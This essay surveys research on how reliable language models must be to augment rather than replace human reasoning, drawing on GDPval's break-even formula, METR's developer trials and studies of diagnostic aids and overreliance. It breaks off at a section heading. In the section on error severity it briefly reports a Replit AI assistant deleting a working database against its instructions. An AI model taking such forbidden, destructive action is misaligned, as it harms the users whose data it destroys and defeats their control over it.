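# How reliable language models must be to augment human reasoning rather than replace it

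## What it means to augment reasoning, and what counts as reliable

Language models are computer programs that learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to respond to requests with text, such as answers, summaries, code or advice. Some of their mistakes are factual errors, often called hallucinations, in which they present false statements as true. Others are inconsistencies, in which the same question gets a different answer when someone repeats it, rewords it or returns to it later in a conversation. Despite these mistakes, people use the models to help them reason and sometimes let the models reason for them, and how much error is tolerable depends on which they are doing.

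Suppose a lawyer has to judge whether a certain clause would hold up in court in each of 100 contracts. Working alone, she gets 70 right, while a language model gets 80 right. The model is probably reliable enough to help her, provided she can use its answers sensibly. Even a much worse model might help if it pointed her to a passage she had missed. Before replacing her with the model, the client would need to compare its 80 correct answers with the number she and the model could get right together, and consider what harm its 20 wrong answers might do.

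### Helping, replacing, and doing better together

Augmentation means that a person reasons better with a model than without it, or equally well with less time, effort or money. Replacement means that the model does the task and no human judgement enters the result. Complementarity is a stricter standard than augmentation, because the person and model together must do better than either does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call complementarity "synergy". Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, use "automation" for replacement and "impairment" for help that leaves the person worse off.

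It is easy to have augmentation without complementarity. Suppose that the lawyer's mistakes and the model's have nothing to do with each other. The 100 contracts then divide like this:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer right | 56 | 14 |
| Lawyer wrong | 24 | 6 |

Because the answer is always yes or no, the two agree on 62 contracts and disagree on 38. If the lawyer lets the agreements stand, her score depends on how she settles the 38. If she tosses a coin for each, she gets 19 of them right on average and 75 overall, which is better than her own 70 and worse than the model's 80. The model has augmented her, although she showed no skill in using it, and the client would have done better with the model alone. To pass 80 she has to settle more than 24 of the 38 correctly, which requires some idea of when the model goes wrong. With perfect judgement on those 38 she would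 reach 94.

The table also gives precise meanings to two terms for misusing a model. Overreliance is accepting the model's wrong answers, which makes her get some of the 14 contracts wrong that she originally had right. Underreliance is rejecting the model's right answers, which means she gets some of the 24 wrong.

Both outcomes occur in experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of studies that used the same design and interface for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the model 73%, and people with the model 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the model 73%, and people with the model 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues guess that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. The hotel-review pattern also occurs with language models. In *AI-Assisted Classification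 under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analysed 643 workers who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two models. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but the stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, did better alone than with a worker.

Augmentation is still worth measuring even after a result like that. As Vaccaro and colleagues point out, law, ethics or safety sometimes rule out full automation, and then the fair comparison is with the person working alone. This applies, for example, to a lawyer who must sign the opinion herself.

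The result in the example depended heavily on the assumption that the two sets of mistakes are unrelated. If the model drew on everything the lawyer knows and more, she would have nothing to add, and the pair could do no better than the model alone, even if she used its answers perfectly. Amin and colleagues build their theory around a related quantity, the overlap, which is the share of the model's evidence that the person already has. Overlap does harm when people fail to notice it. In their medical example, a physician does not realise that a recommendation already takes the key test results into account, and so counts them twice.

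The augmentation threshold is the reliability above which using the model beats working without it. The replacement threshold, which some papers call the automation threshold, is the reliability above which the model alone beats the person using it. Both depend on the user as well as the model, and the first also depends heavily on how much time or money the user spends checking whether the output is good enough. If checking the model's view of a contract takes a lawyer as long as reading the contract without the model, most of the benefit is gone.

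### Four parts of reliability

The lawyer needs to know more than that the model is right four times in five. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines how engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry treat reliability, and finds that none of these fields considers an average success rate enough. For someone reasoning with a model, four things matter: how often it is right (accuracy), how steady it is across repeats and rewordings (consistency), how well its confidence tracks its correctness (calibration), and how bad its failures are (severity).

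Accuracy is the familiar part of reliability. For long tasks, researchers often express it as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with a two-hour horizon at a 50% success rate completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours.

A model's accuracy doesn't show where its errors fall. Suppose two models are each right on 80 of the lawyer's 100 contracts. The first model's errors are scattered, with nothing to identify them. The second is right on every ordinary contract and wrong on the 20 that have an amendment attached, which anyone can see at a glance. The lawyer has time to do 20 contracts herself, at her usual 70% accuracy. With the second model, she does the 20 amended contracts and gets 14 right, for a total of 94. (On yes-or-no questions she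 could do better by reversing the model's answers on those 20, but real blind spots are rarely so consistent.) With the first model, she can only pick 20 contracts at random. She gets 14 of those right and the model gets about 64 of the other 80, for a total of about 78, which is slightly worse than the model's 80 alone.

Consistency is a separate matter. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by running each task many times, taking the success rate *p*, computing (2*p* − 1)², and averaging over tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. "Scattered" errors can therefore mean two things. If the model has a fresh 80% chance of getting each contract right on every run, its consistency is only 0.36, but asking five times and taking the majority answer raises its expected accuracy to about 94%, provided the runs are independent. If it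 gets the same 20 contracts wrong on every run, its consistency is 1 and repetition doesn't help, so a consistent model can still be unpredictable. Rabanser and colleagues test consistency under rewording separately, by paraphrasing the instructions and comparing success rates, since a system that handles "cancel my subscription" may fail on "end my plan".

The lawyer's gain from the second model depended on her knowing about the amendments. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) describes such knowledge as a mental model, which in its simplest form is a rule for which inputs the person trusts the system to get right. People can use such rules to work around a system's flaws. For a user study in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), researchers planted specific flaws in systems that fought simulated battles. One system failed whenever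 there was an enemy in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. A participant who understood this could lure the enemy out of that quadrant before the flaw took effect. The paper also suggests, plausibly but without measuring it, that a simpler, more consistent and less capable system may make the better teammate.

Many experiments give people no chance to form such rules. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reexamined the 74 studies in an earlier meta-analysis and found that most did not include features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether they had been right. Studies that gave this feedback showed somewhat higher synergy, but the studies also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't establish that feedback was the cause.

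A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Calibration alone has limited use. A model that was right about 80 of the 100 contracts and attached "80% sure" to all of them would be perfectly calibrated, but the lawyer would have no idea which ones to check. She also needs what Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination, which is higher confidence on the right answers than on the wrong ones. The Brier score, a standard measure that rewards both, is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. The model that is always 80% sure scores 0.16, while one that put 100% on each right answer and 0% on each wrong one would score zero.

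The severity of errors also matters. Twenty wrong answers that each make the client send an extra letter are less serious than nineteen harmless ones and one that loses a lawsuit. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a working database although its instructions forbade it. They score this kind of risk as the probability of breaking a rule times the expected severity, with a weight of 0.25 for low severity and 1 for high. On that scale, one high-severity violation in a hundred tasks counts the same as four low-severity ones, and not every client would accept that trade-off. They leave severity out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe.

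### Where the ambition comes from

These measures mostly score answers. The people who first proposed thinking with computers wanted more than better answers, and they did not worry much about the machine being wrong. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) described tracking his own working hours in 1957 and concluded that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think: finding information, plotting graphs, and converting other people's figures into comparable form. He proposed that people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers do the routine work in between. He described computers as fast and very accurate but narrow, and people as flexible but noisy. A language model fits neither description well, because it will offer a hypothesis or an evaluation on request but may get a date wrong.

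Licklider also anticipated replacement. He distinguished his partnership from "semi-automatic" systems, in which the remaining people do whatever engineers have failed to automate and are there more to help than to be helped. He conceded that machines might one day outdo the brain at most of its work, after a "fairly long interim" of joint effort. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would do little military thinking of their own before 1980. From that estimate, Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

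Engelbart (1962) named the goal in *Augmenting Human Intellect* and defined it broadly as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, to understand it as far as he needs to, and to derive solutions. This includes finding solutions faster and gaining a useful grasp of something that was previously too complex to understand. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person together with his tools, language and methods. His example is an architect at a screen whose computer "clerk" works out, among other things, that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect never checks the clerk's arithmetic, and Engelbart seems to have assumed it would be right.

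Carter and Nielsen (2017), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, separate two uses of computers. In cognitive outsourcing, a person gives the computer a problem and takes its answer. In cognitive transformation, the person learns new operations to think with, as geometers did when Descartes showed them how to express shapes in algebra. Their main example is a tool that makes any typeface bolder or more slanted, using a neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts. The results are crude, and the model often leaves the tail off a capital Q, but a designer sees the mistake at once, so it does little harm. Carter and Nielsen hold that transformation would be worth pursuing even if machines came to exceed people at most cognitive tasks, much as people still enjoy learning chess. If they are right, there would still be a case for augmentation after machines crossed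 the replacement threshold, but it would rest on different grounds.

Errors in fluent prose are hard to see. In *Epistemic Rubber Ducking with Large Language Models*, Appleton (2023) discussed GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and which answered only about 15% of common web questions correctly without worked examples. She argued that trust is all or nothing, because even if 90 of 100 answers are right, a reader doesn't know which ten are false. This is true of scattered errors but much less true of errors with a recognisable pattern. She proposed using such models to prompt reflection instead of asking them for facts. Programmers sometimes explain a problem aloud to a rubber duck and find the fault themselves as they talk. A language model could serve the same purpose for beliefs and arguments, asking questions and raising objections that the person is free to ignore. A model used this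 way needs very little factual accuracy, because the person makes all the claims. In a note added in 2026, Appleton calls the models of that time quaint but stands by the core of the argument.

There are roughly four current views on how reliable a model must be to augment human reasoning. The first is that a fallible model helps whenever a person can easily check its work, however often it is wrong. The second is that a model must be very reliable to help, because people accept wrong answers they could have caught. The third is that helping is a stage on the way to replacement, and that as models improve, people will contribute less and eventually make the result worse. The fourth is that reliability matters less than design and incentives, including whether people and models compete for the same work.

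## The view that a fallible model helps whenever its work is cheap to check

A wrong answer does little damage if the person who asked for it can spot it quickly and throw it away. On this view, a model's error rate matters less than how long it takes to tell a good output from a bad one. Appleton worried that someone with 90 true answers and ten false ones can't tell which are which, but they can find out if each answer takes only a few seconds to look up.

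*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, puts this idea into a formula. The formula estimates how much time a professional would save by trying a model on a task, reviewing the output, and doing the task herself if the output wasn't good enough.

### The break-even point

Suppose that a task takes the professional *H* minutes without help. If she tries the model first, it needs *M* minutes to produce something and she needs *R* minutes to review it. With probability *w* the output is good enough and she is done. Otherwise she discards it and does the whole task herself. Her expected time is

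*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

This is less than *H* whenever *w* is greater than (*M* + *R*)/*H*. She reviews the model's work every time but saves *H* minutes only when the model succeeds, so the time saved by the successes has to make up for the time spent on all the reviews.

In the data that Patwardhan and colleagues collected, *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* averaged 109. The models took less than five minutes on average, so *M* barely matters, and the break-even point is about 109/404, or 27%. A model could fail on almost three-quarters of the tasks without costing the professional any time overall. With *M* left out, the formula gives these results:

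| Chance that the output is good enough (*w*) | Expected minutes per task | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 432 | 0.93 |
| 27% | 404 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 351 | 1.15 |
| 60% | 271 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 190 | 2.1 |
| 95% | 129 | 3.1 |
| 100% | 109 | 3.7 |

Even a perfect model makes her only 3.7 times as fast, because she still reviews every output. She could go faster only by skipping some reviews, and the argument for replacement starts from that limit.

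Shorter reviews lower the break-even point. If the professional could review an output in half the time, it would fall to about 13%, and she would save as many minutes as if *w* had risen by 13 percentage points. If a review took ten minutes, the break-even point would be 2.5%, and a model that was wrong 19 times out of 20 would still save her about ten minutes per task. If a review took as long as doing the work, the break-even point would be 100%.

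The argument depends on two assumptions, one of which is that review catches the errors. In the formula, the reviewer accepts every good output and rejects every bad one, so a bad output that she accepted would count as time saved. People do miss errors, and the view that the reliability bar is high is based on this fact.

The other assumption is that people know when to try the model. The 27% applies to someone who tries it on every task, and a person who can choose her tasks well can benefit from a much lower average success rate. Suppose a model succeeds on 65% of a quarter of her tasks and 5% of the rest, which is 20% overall. She loses an average of about 28 minutes per task if she tries it on all of them, but if she tries it only on the promising quarter, she saves about 154 minutes on each of those. As long as she can recognise the promising tasks, the model's average reliability could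 be very low. If she misjudges them, she can lose time with a model that would have helped had she used it more selectively.

### The tasks behind the numbers

The averages come from GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, including lawyers, nurses and engineers, based the tasks on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design drawing. Other people reviewed each task about five times before it entered the set.

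For 220 of the tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts in the relevant occupation to compare a professional's work with a model's, without telling them which was which. Each comparison typically took more than an hour. The graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, and they may sometimes have guessed the source from its style, since OpenAI's models often used dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. In the savings formula, *w* is the share of comparisons in which the grader preferred the model's version outright. *H* came from the professionals' own estimates, which other experts checked, and *R* came from software that timed the graders.

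Patwardhan and colleagues then estimated the savings for four OpenAI models. They made one estimate for a professional who tries the model once and another for a professional who keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough.

| Model | *w* | Speed-up, one try | Speed-up, repeated tries | Cost saving, one try | Cost saving, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
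| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

(The cost columns show how many times cheaper the work becomes, so a figure below 1 is a loss.)

GPT-5 produced its outputs about 90 times as fast as the professionals, but review and rework reduced the overall speed-up to 12%. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was below the break-even point, so using it would have taken a professional longer than working without it, and repeated tries would have made the loss much worse. The break-even point is the same for one try and for many, so repeated tries help only when the model is above it.

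The figures for repeated tries also depend on each new attempt having the same chance of success as the last. They are too pessimistic if the professional improves her instructions after each failure and gets faster at reviewing, as Patwardhan and colleagues expect, but too optimistic if the model keeps failing on the same tasks.

Several choices in the analysis disadvantage the models. A model succeeds only if it beats an experienced professional, although adequate work is often enough. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing outputs, they most often rated them "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If those ratings are representative, at most about 18% of all GPT-5's outputs were unfit for use. A professional who accepted the rest would work about twice as fast as she does alone. In the formula, she also starts from scratch after a failure,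 when in practice she could often repair the draft.

Other choices favour the models, most importantly the use of averages across tasks of different lengths. The models won most often on tasks under two hours and less often as tasks got longer, so their successes saved less time than the averages imply. Suppose that half the tasks take 100 minutes and the model succeeds on 60% of them, while the other half take 708 minutes and it succeeds on 20%. The averages are still *H* = 404 and *w* = 40%, but the model saves only about 101 minutes of work per task instead of 162, which is less than the 109 minutes a review takes.

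The requests were also unusually complete. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. In an office, someone has to spend time finding these details and writing them down, and the formula leaves that time out. It also has no term for harm, so a catastrophic failure counts the same as any other. The experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud.

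Even the value of *H* is uncertain, because a table elsewhere in the paper gives a mean of 9.5 hours for the same 220 tasks. Using that mean would put the break-even point at 19%. The 27% is best read as a rough estimate of the threshold for this kind of work.

Newer models are well past it. GDPval's headline scores count ties as well as wins. On that measure, GPT-4o scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, and the best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. Arora's *GDPVAL* (2025) gives 70.9% for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. An output that ties with a professional's is presumably good enough to use. If *w* is 70.9%, and *H* and *R* haven't changed, the professional works about 1.8 times as fast as she would alone.

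More recent results are harder to put into the formula because they rank models against each other, without a human professional in the comparison, and so don't give a value for *w*. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs its own version of the test and reports Elo ratings, the kind used to rank chess players. In September 2026, it rated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On the usual Elo scale, the older model would win about 56% of comparisons between the two. Astra took far fewer steps per task, 24 against 45, which may partly explain its lower rating.

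### When checking is cheap

GDPval's ratio of review time to working time averages very different kinds of work. Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*, uses "asymmetry of verification" for the idea that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. For example, a sudoku may take an hour to fill in and a minute to check. OKX's *Trendaavat aiheet* page, which summarizes Wei's post, adds questions whose answers take about 100 websites to find but are easy to confirm. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as working it out.

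Much intellectual work has parts that are easy to check. If a model supplies a quotation and a link to its source, a reader can search the source for the words, although judging whether the quotation is fair to its context takes longer. If a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a program can check every step, and the mathematician only has to confirm that the theorem is the one she wanted. A programmer can run tests to see whether code gives the right results.

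A summary of research takes much more work to check. The reader can look up each claim, but to find out whether the summary leaves out an important study she has to search the literature herself, which is most of the work of writing the summary. A strategic judgement, such as whether a company should enter a new market, is even harder to check, because nobody will know the outcome for years and a good decision may turn out badly. NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* ("AI will end up doing everything that is easy to verify"), summarises two similar examples from Wei: checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a scientific hypothesis that is easy to propose may take years to test.

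People can also make checking easier by preparing for it. Wei's examples, according to NOTA6, are an answer key for competition mathematics and a thorough set of tests for a program. This preparation takes time, so it is most useful when many outputs share it. Spending a day writing tests for a single function is probably a waste, but it might be worthwhile if the same tests are then used to check a hundred attempts.

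Quick checks are often incomplete. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives the example of a calculator that reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the answer is 127. Someone who checks only the last digit would miss this error, though they would catch an answer of 138.

Software tests have the same weakness. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming problems with tests that decide whether a model has solved them. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked people who maintain some of the projects to review AI-written solutions. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests.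 The AI systems, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance to respond to feedback as a human programmer would, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what they can do.

A quick, incomplete check can still be very useful if it comes before the slow one. Suppose that a test that takes no time rejects 80% of a model's outputs, all of them bad, and that half of the remaining 20% are good enough. The model's overall success rate is only 10%, so by GDPval's averages, a professional who reviewed every output would lose a lot of time. But if she reviews only the outputs that pass, she spends about 22 minutes per task on reviews and saves about 40 minutes of work. The break-even point of 27% now applies only to the outputs that pass, and half of those are good. This is probably the best argument for a very low threshold, because the model can be wrong nine times out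 of ten and still help if a quick test removes most of its failures.

A second model could review the work, but perhaps not as well as a human expert. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automatic grader for GDPval that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement among the experts. They don't consider it a full substitute for expert graders, and it agreed with the experts less when it graded OpenAI's more capable models. A system that includes a checking step also may not act on the result. In one group of logic problems, Kawada and Kellis found that models that had correctly judged a supplied answer to be wrong still used it 93% to 100% of the time.

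Models may also improve faster at work that is easy to check. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. Developers can let a model attempt the task many times and reward the attempts that pass. According to NOTA6's summary, the conditions that help most are an objective right answer, a check that takes seconds and can run on many attempts at once, a result that tracks real quality, and a score that can rank attempts instead of only passing or failing them. If the law holds, people will find models useful first in the work that is easiest to check, and the models will also improve fastest at that work.

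### A trial with experienced programmers

Programming should suit this view well, since programmers have tests, can undo any change, and already review one another's work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR tested whether AI tools saved programmers time. They recruited 16 developers of open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

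The developers listed real tasks they needed to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then determined whether they could use AI on each of the 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They earned $150 an hour, recorded their screens, and reported how long they spent on each task, including time spent on any changes a colleague asked for afterwards.

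Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the assistant's suggestions. With GDPval's ratio of review time to working time, a success rate of 44% would have made them about 20% faster. But an accepted suggestion is only part of a task, and it often needs more work. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One reported wasting at least an hour on attempts that he threw away.

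Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's work took 9% of their time and waiting for it took 4%, so review doesn't explain the whole loss. They also spent time writing instructions, which the GDPval formula leaves out, and were idle slightly more of the time.

Their experience probably raised the threshold as well. Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence that AI slowed the developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best. Someone who already knows how to fix a bug has a small *H*, but still has to read whatever the assistant writes. *H* is larger in unfamiliar work, so the assistant can save more time. One developer using a tool called Git hooks for the first time thought the job would have taken him three more hours without AI.

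The result casts doubt on the assumption that people know when to try AI. The developers were free to ignore it, so if they had used it only where it saved time, they should not have ended up slower. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, but wrong about whether AI would help. Some found that the work took less effort with AI, which is a benefit if the result is the same, even if the work takes longer. Becker and colleagues couldn't tell how much this contributed to the slowdown. They also warn against generalising from a small group of experts working on very large projects.

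METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported the results in February. When AI was allowed, tasks took returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and new recruits 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). METR writes the first figure as a "speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means that the time fell. Both intervals include a small slowdown.

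METR calls these data an unreliable signal, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided submitting any job that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. The trial therefore tended to miss the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. A cut in pay to $50 an hour may have put off other developers. Those who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

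The second trial offers a hint that people have some idea of when to try AI. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The reanalysis can't correct for the tasks the developers held back.

As of October 2026, METR has not published a newer trial that settles the question. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, an article updated that month, concludes that METR's later estimates can't reliably establish the current gains. It says reviewers already have more code than they can handle, and therefore argues for tools that improve review and catch errors.

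In its most recent survey on productivity, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Part of the gap may come from tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick, such as building a dashboard the project doesn't much need.

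There are good reasons to doubt the answers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the resulting work in two of these cases, and was confident that both people had overstated the gain. The median respondent also thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in the first trial were working more slowly with AI but believed they were working faster. With GDPval's review times, a threefold speed-up would require about 94% of outputs to be good enough. If the respondents really are working that fast, they have probably found much quicker ways to check the output, or have stopped checking some of it.

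## The view that the bar is high because people accept wrong answers

On this view, a model has to be right most of the time before it helps, because professionals who stop checking its work, or check it badly, let too many of its mistakes through. The best-known estimate of how often it must be right comes from research on diagnostic aids, which are systems that indicate whether something is wrong, such as an alarm that warns a pilot about another aircraft.

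### The 0.70 crossover

*The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) pooled 20 studies of diagnostic aids that sometimes made mistakes. The studies supplied 35 data points, each comparing people's performance with and without an aid. Wickens and Dixon fitted a line relating the difference in performance to the aid's reliability, the share of cases it judged correctly. The line crossed zero at about 0.70, so on average, people performed worse with an aid below that level than with no aid.

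Reliability mattered more when people had other demanding work at the same time. A busy operator has little attention left for the raw data, so she relies more on the aid and has more to lose if it is bad. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), put the crossover at a reliability of about 0.75 and note that people may keep depending on aids below it even when they would do better to ignore them.

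A bad aid does harm only if people give it too much weight, since they can ignore it. Suppose the lawyer, who is right about 70 contracts in 100, gets help from a model that is right about 60. If their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on 46 contracts, and she is right about 28 of those. She still scores 70 if she ignores the model, but she averages 65 if she settles each disagreement by tossing a coin. Tossing a coin puts her average score halfway between her own and the model's, so her crossover is 70%. A lawyer who was right 85% of the time would have a crossover of 85%. The crossover therefore depends on the person's skill and on how she settles disagreements. Wickens and Dixon's figure of 0.70, which matches the first lawyer's by coincidence, is an average over many kinds of people and tasks.

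In a later experiment, people made the opposite mistake and relied too little on automated aids. Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people a yes-or-no detection task, either without help or with an aid that was 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The two better aids improved performance and the 60% aid did not, which is consistent with a crossover between 60% and 85%. But people gave all three aids too little weight. This hardly mattered with the 60% aid, which deserved little weight anyway, but they missed much of the benefit the 96% aid could have provided.

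Two aids with the same reliability can have different effects. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a cursor on a target with a joystick while an alert warned them of possible collisions on a small traffic display. In both experiments, the alert was correct for 60 of 80 aircraft. Its 20 errors were 10 missed conflicts and 10 false alarms in the first experiment, and 4 missed conflicts and 16 false alarms in the second. Pilots in the second experiment complied less readily with the alert, but they detected conflicts more accurately and kept the cursor on target better. They could presumably pay more attention to the joystick because they could trust the alert when it was silent.

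The same distinction applies when a lawyer asks a language model to flag risky clauses. If it flags too many, she wastes time reading harmless ones and may start to ignore its warnings, but if it flags too few, she may never read a risky clause that it missed. Automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's advice over other evidence, covers both following a wrong warning and assuming that nothing is wrong when there is no warning.

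### From alarms to fluent answers

The 0.70 figure doesn't apply to language models. If conflicts are as common as non-conflicts, an alarm can be right half the time by chance, so one that is right 60% of the time provides very little information. But a model that names the right precedent for a legal question 60% of the time provides much more, because a random guess would almost never be right. An aid's value depends on how much better it is than guessing and how easily the person can check it.

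The finding that people keep depending on poor aids does seem to apply to language models, and there are reasons to expect the problem to be worse. Unlike an alarm, a language model usually gives reasons for its answer. Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, an opinion essay, suggests that readers are primed to trust fluent language and so take plausible wording as a sign of truth.

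*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Participants answered 30 questions alone, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular answer in each conversation. In the first four, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The researchers used the fifth to measure how persuasive the model still was.

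When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right model persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong model 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the model's influence. People generally started out trusting the model and trusted it less only after seeing evidence that it was wrong. In another experiment, conversations were substantially more persuasive than a one-line hint that gave an answer.

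These were unusually hard conditions. In a preliminary test, people answered the questions correctly only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, so they had little knowledge with which to resist a bad argument. The model was also following instructions to defend false answers, whereas an ordinary model may drop a mistake when someone questions it. Even so, the result shows why experience with alarms may be a poor guide. An operator usually finds out soon afterwards that an alarm was false, but someone who asks a model about a medical symptom or a point of history may never learn that the answer was wrong.

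### What missed errors do to the break-even point

In the GDPval formula, the reviewer rejects every bad output. To drop that assumption, let *d* be the share of bad outputs she catches and *L* the cost, in minutes, of each one she misses. A bad output that she catches costs her *H* minutes, because she then does the task herself. Ignoring the few minutes the model takes, her expected cost is

*R* + (1 − *w*)(*dH* + (1 − *d*)*L*)

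This is less than *H*, the cost of working without the model, when

1 − *w* < (*H* − *R*) / (*dH* + (1 − *d*)*L*)

The left side is the model's failure rate, so the right side is the highest failure rate at which using it still pays. With *H* at 404 minutes and *R* at 109, as in GDPval, the model must succeed at least this often:

| Share of bad outputs caught (*d*) | Missed error costs *H* | Missed error costs 10*H* | Missed error costs 100*H* |
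|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 95% | 27% | 50% | 88% |
| 80% | 27% | 74% | 96% |
| 50% | 27% | 87% | 99% |

The first column shows that bad review doesn't matter if fixing a missed error takes no longer than redoing the task. In the middle column, fixing a missed error takes about 67 hours, as it might for a contract that both sides have already signed. Missing one bad output in 20 then raises the threshold from 27% to 50%, and missing half of them raises it to 87%. This is the strongest argument for a high bar, because even ordinary lapses by people who aren't especially gullible can raise it a lot when mistakes take long to fix.

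More careful review helps, but it takes time. If the professional catches 80% of bad outputs in 109 minutes and 95% in twice that time, the longer review lowers the threshold only from 74% to 68%. If relying on the model weakens the skills she uses to review its outputs, *d* will fall over time.

These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured *d* or *L* for the GDPval tasks. The formula also assumes the person's own work has no errors, which favours working alone. Suppose she makes an undetected mistake on 10% of the tasks she does herself, and each does as much harm as a model mistake she misses. With *L* at ten times *H* and *d* at 80%, the threshold falls from 74% to 52%, so whether a high bar for the model makes sense depends on how often the person gets things wrong.

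### Whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones

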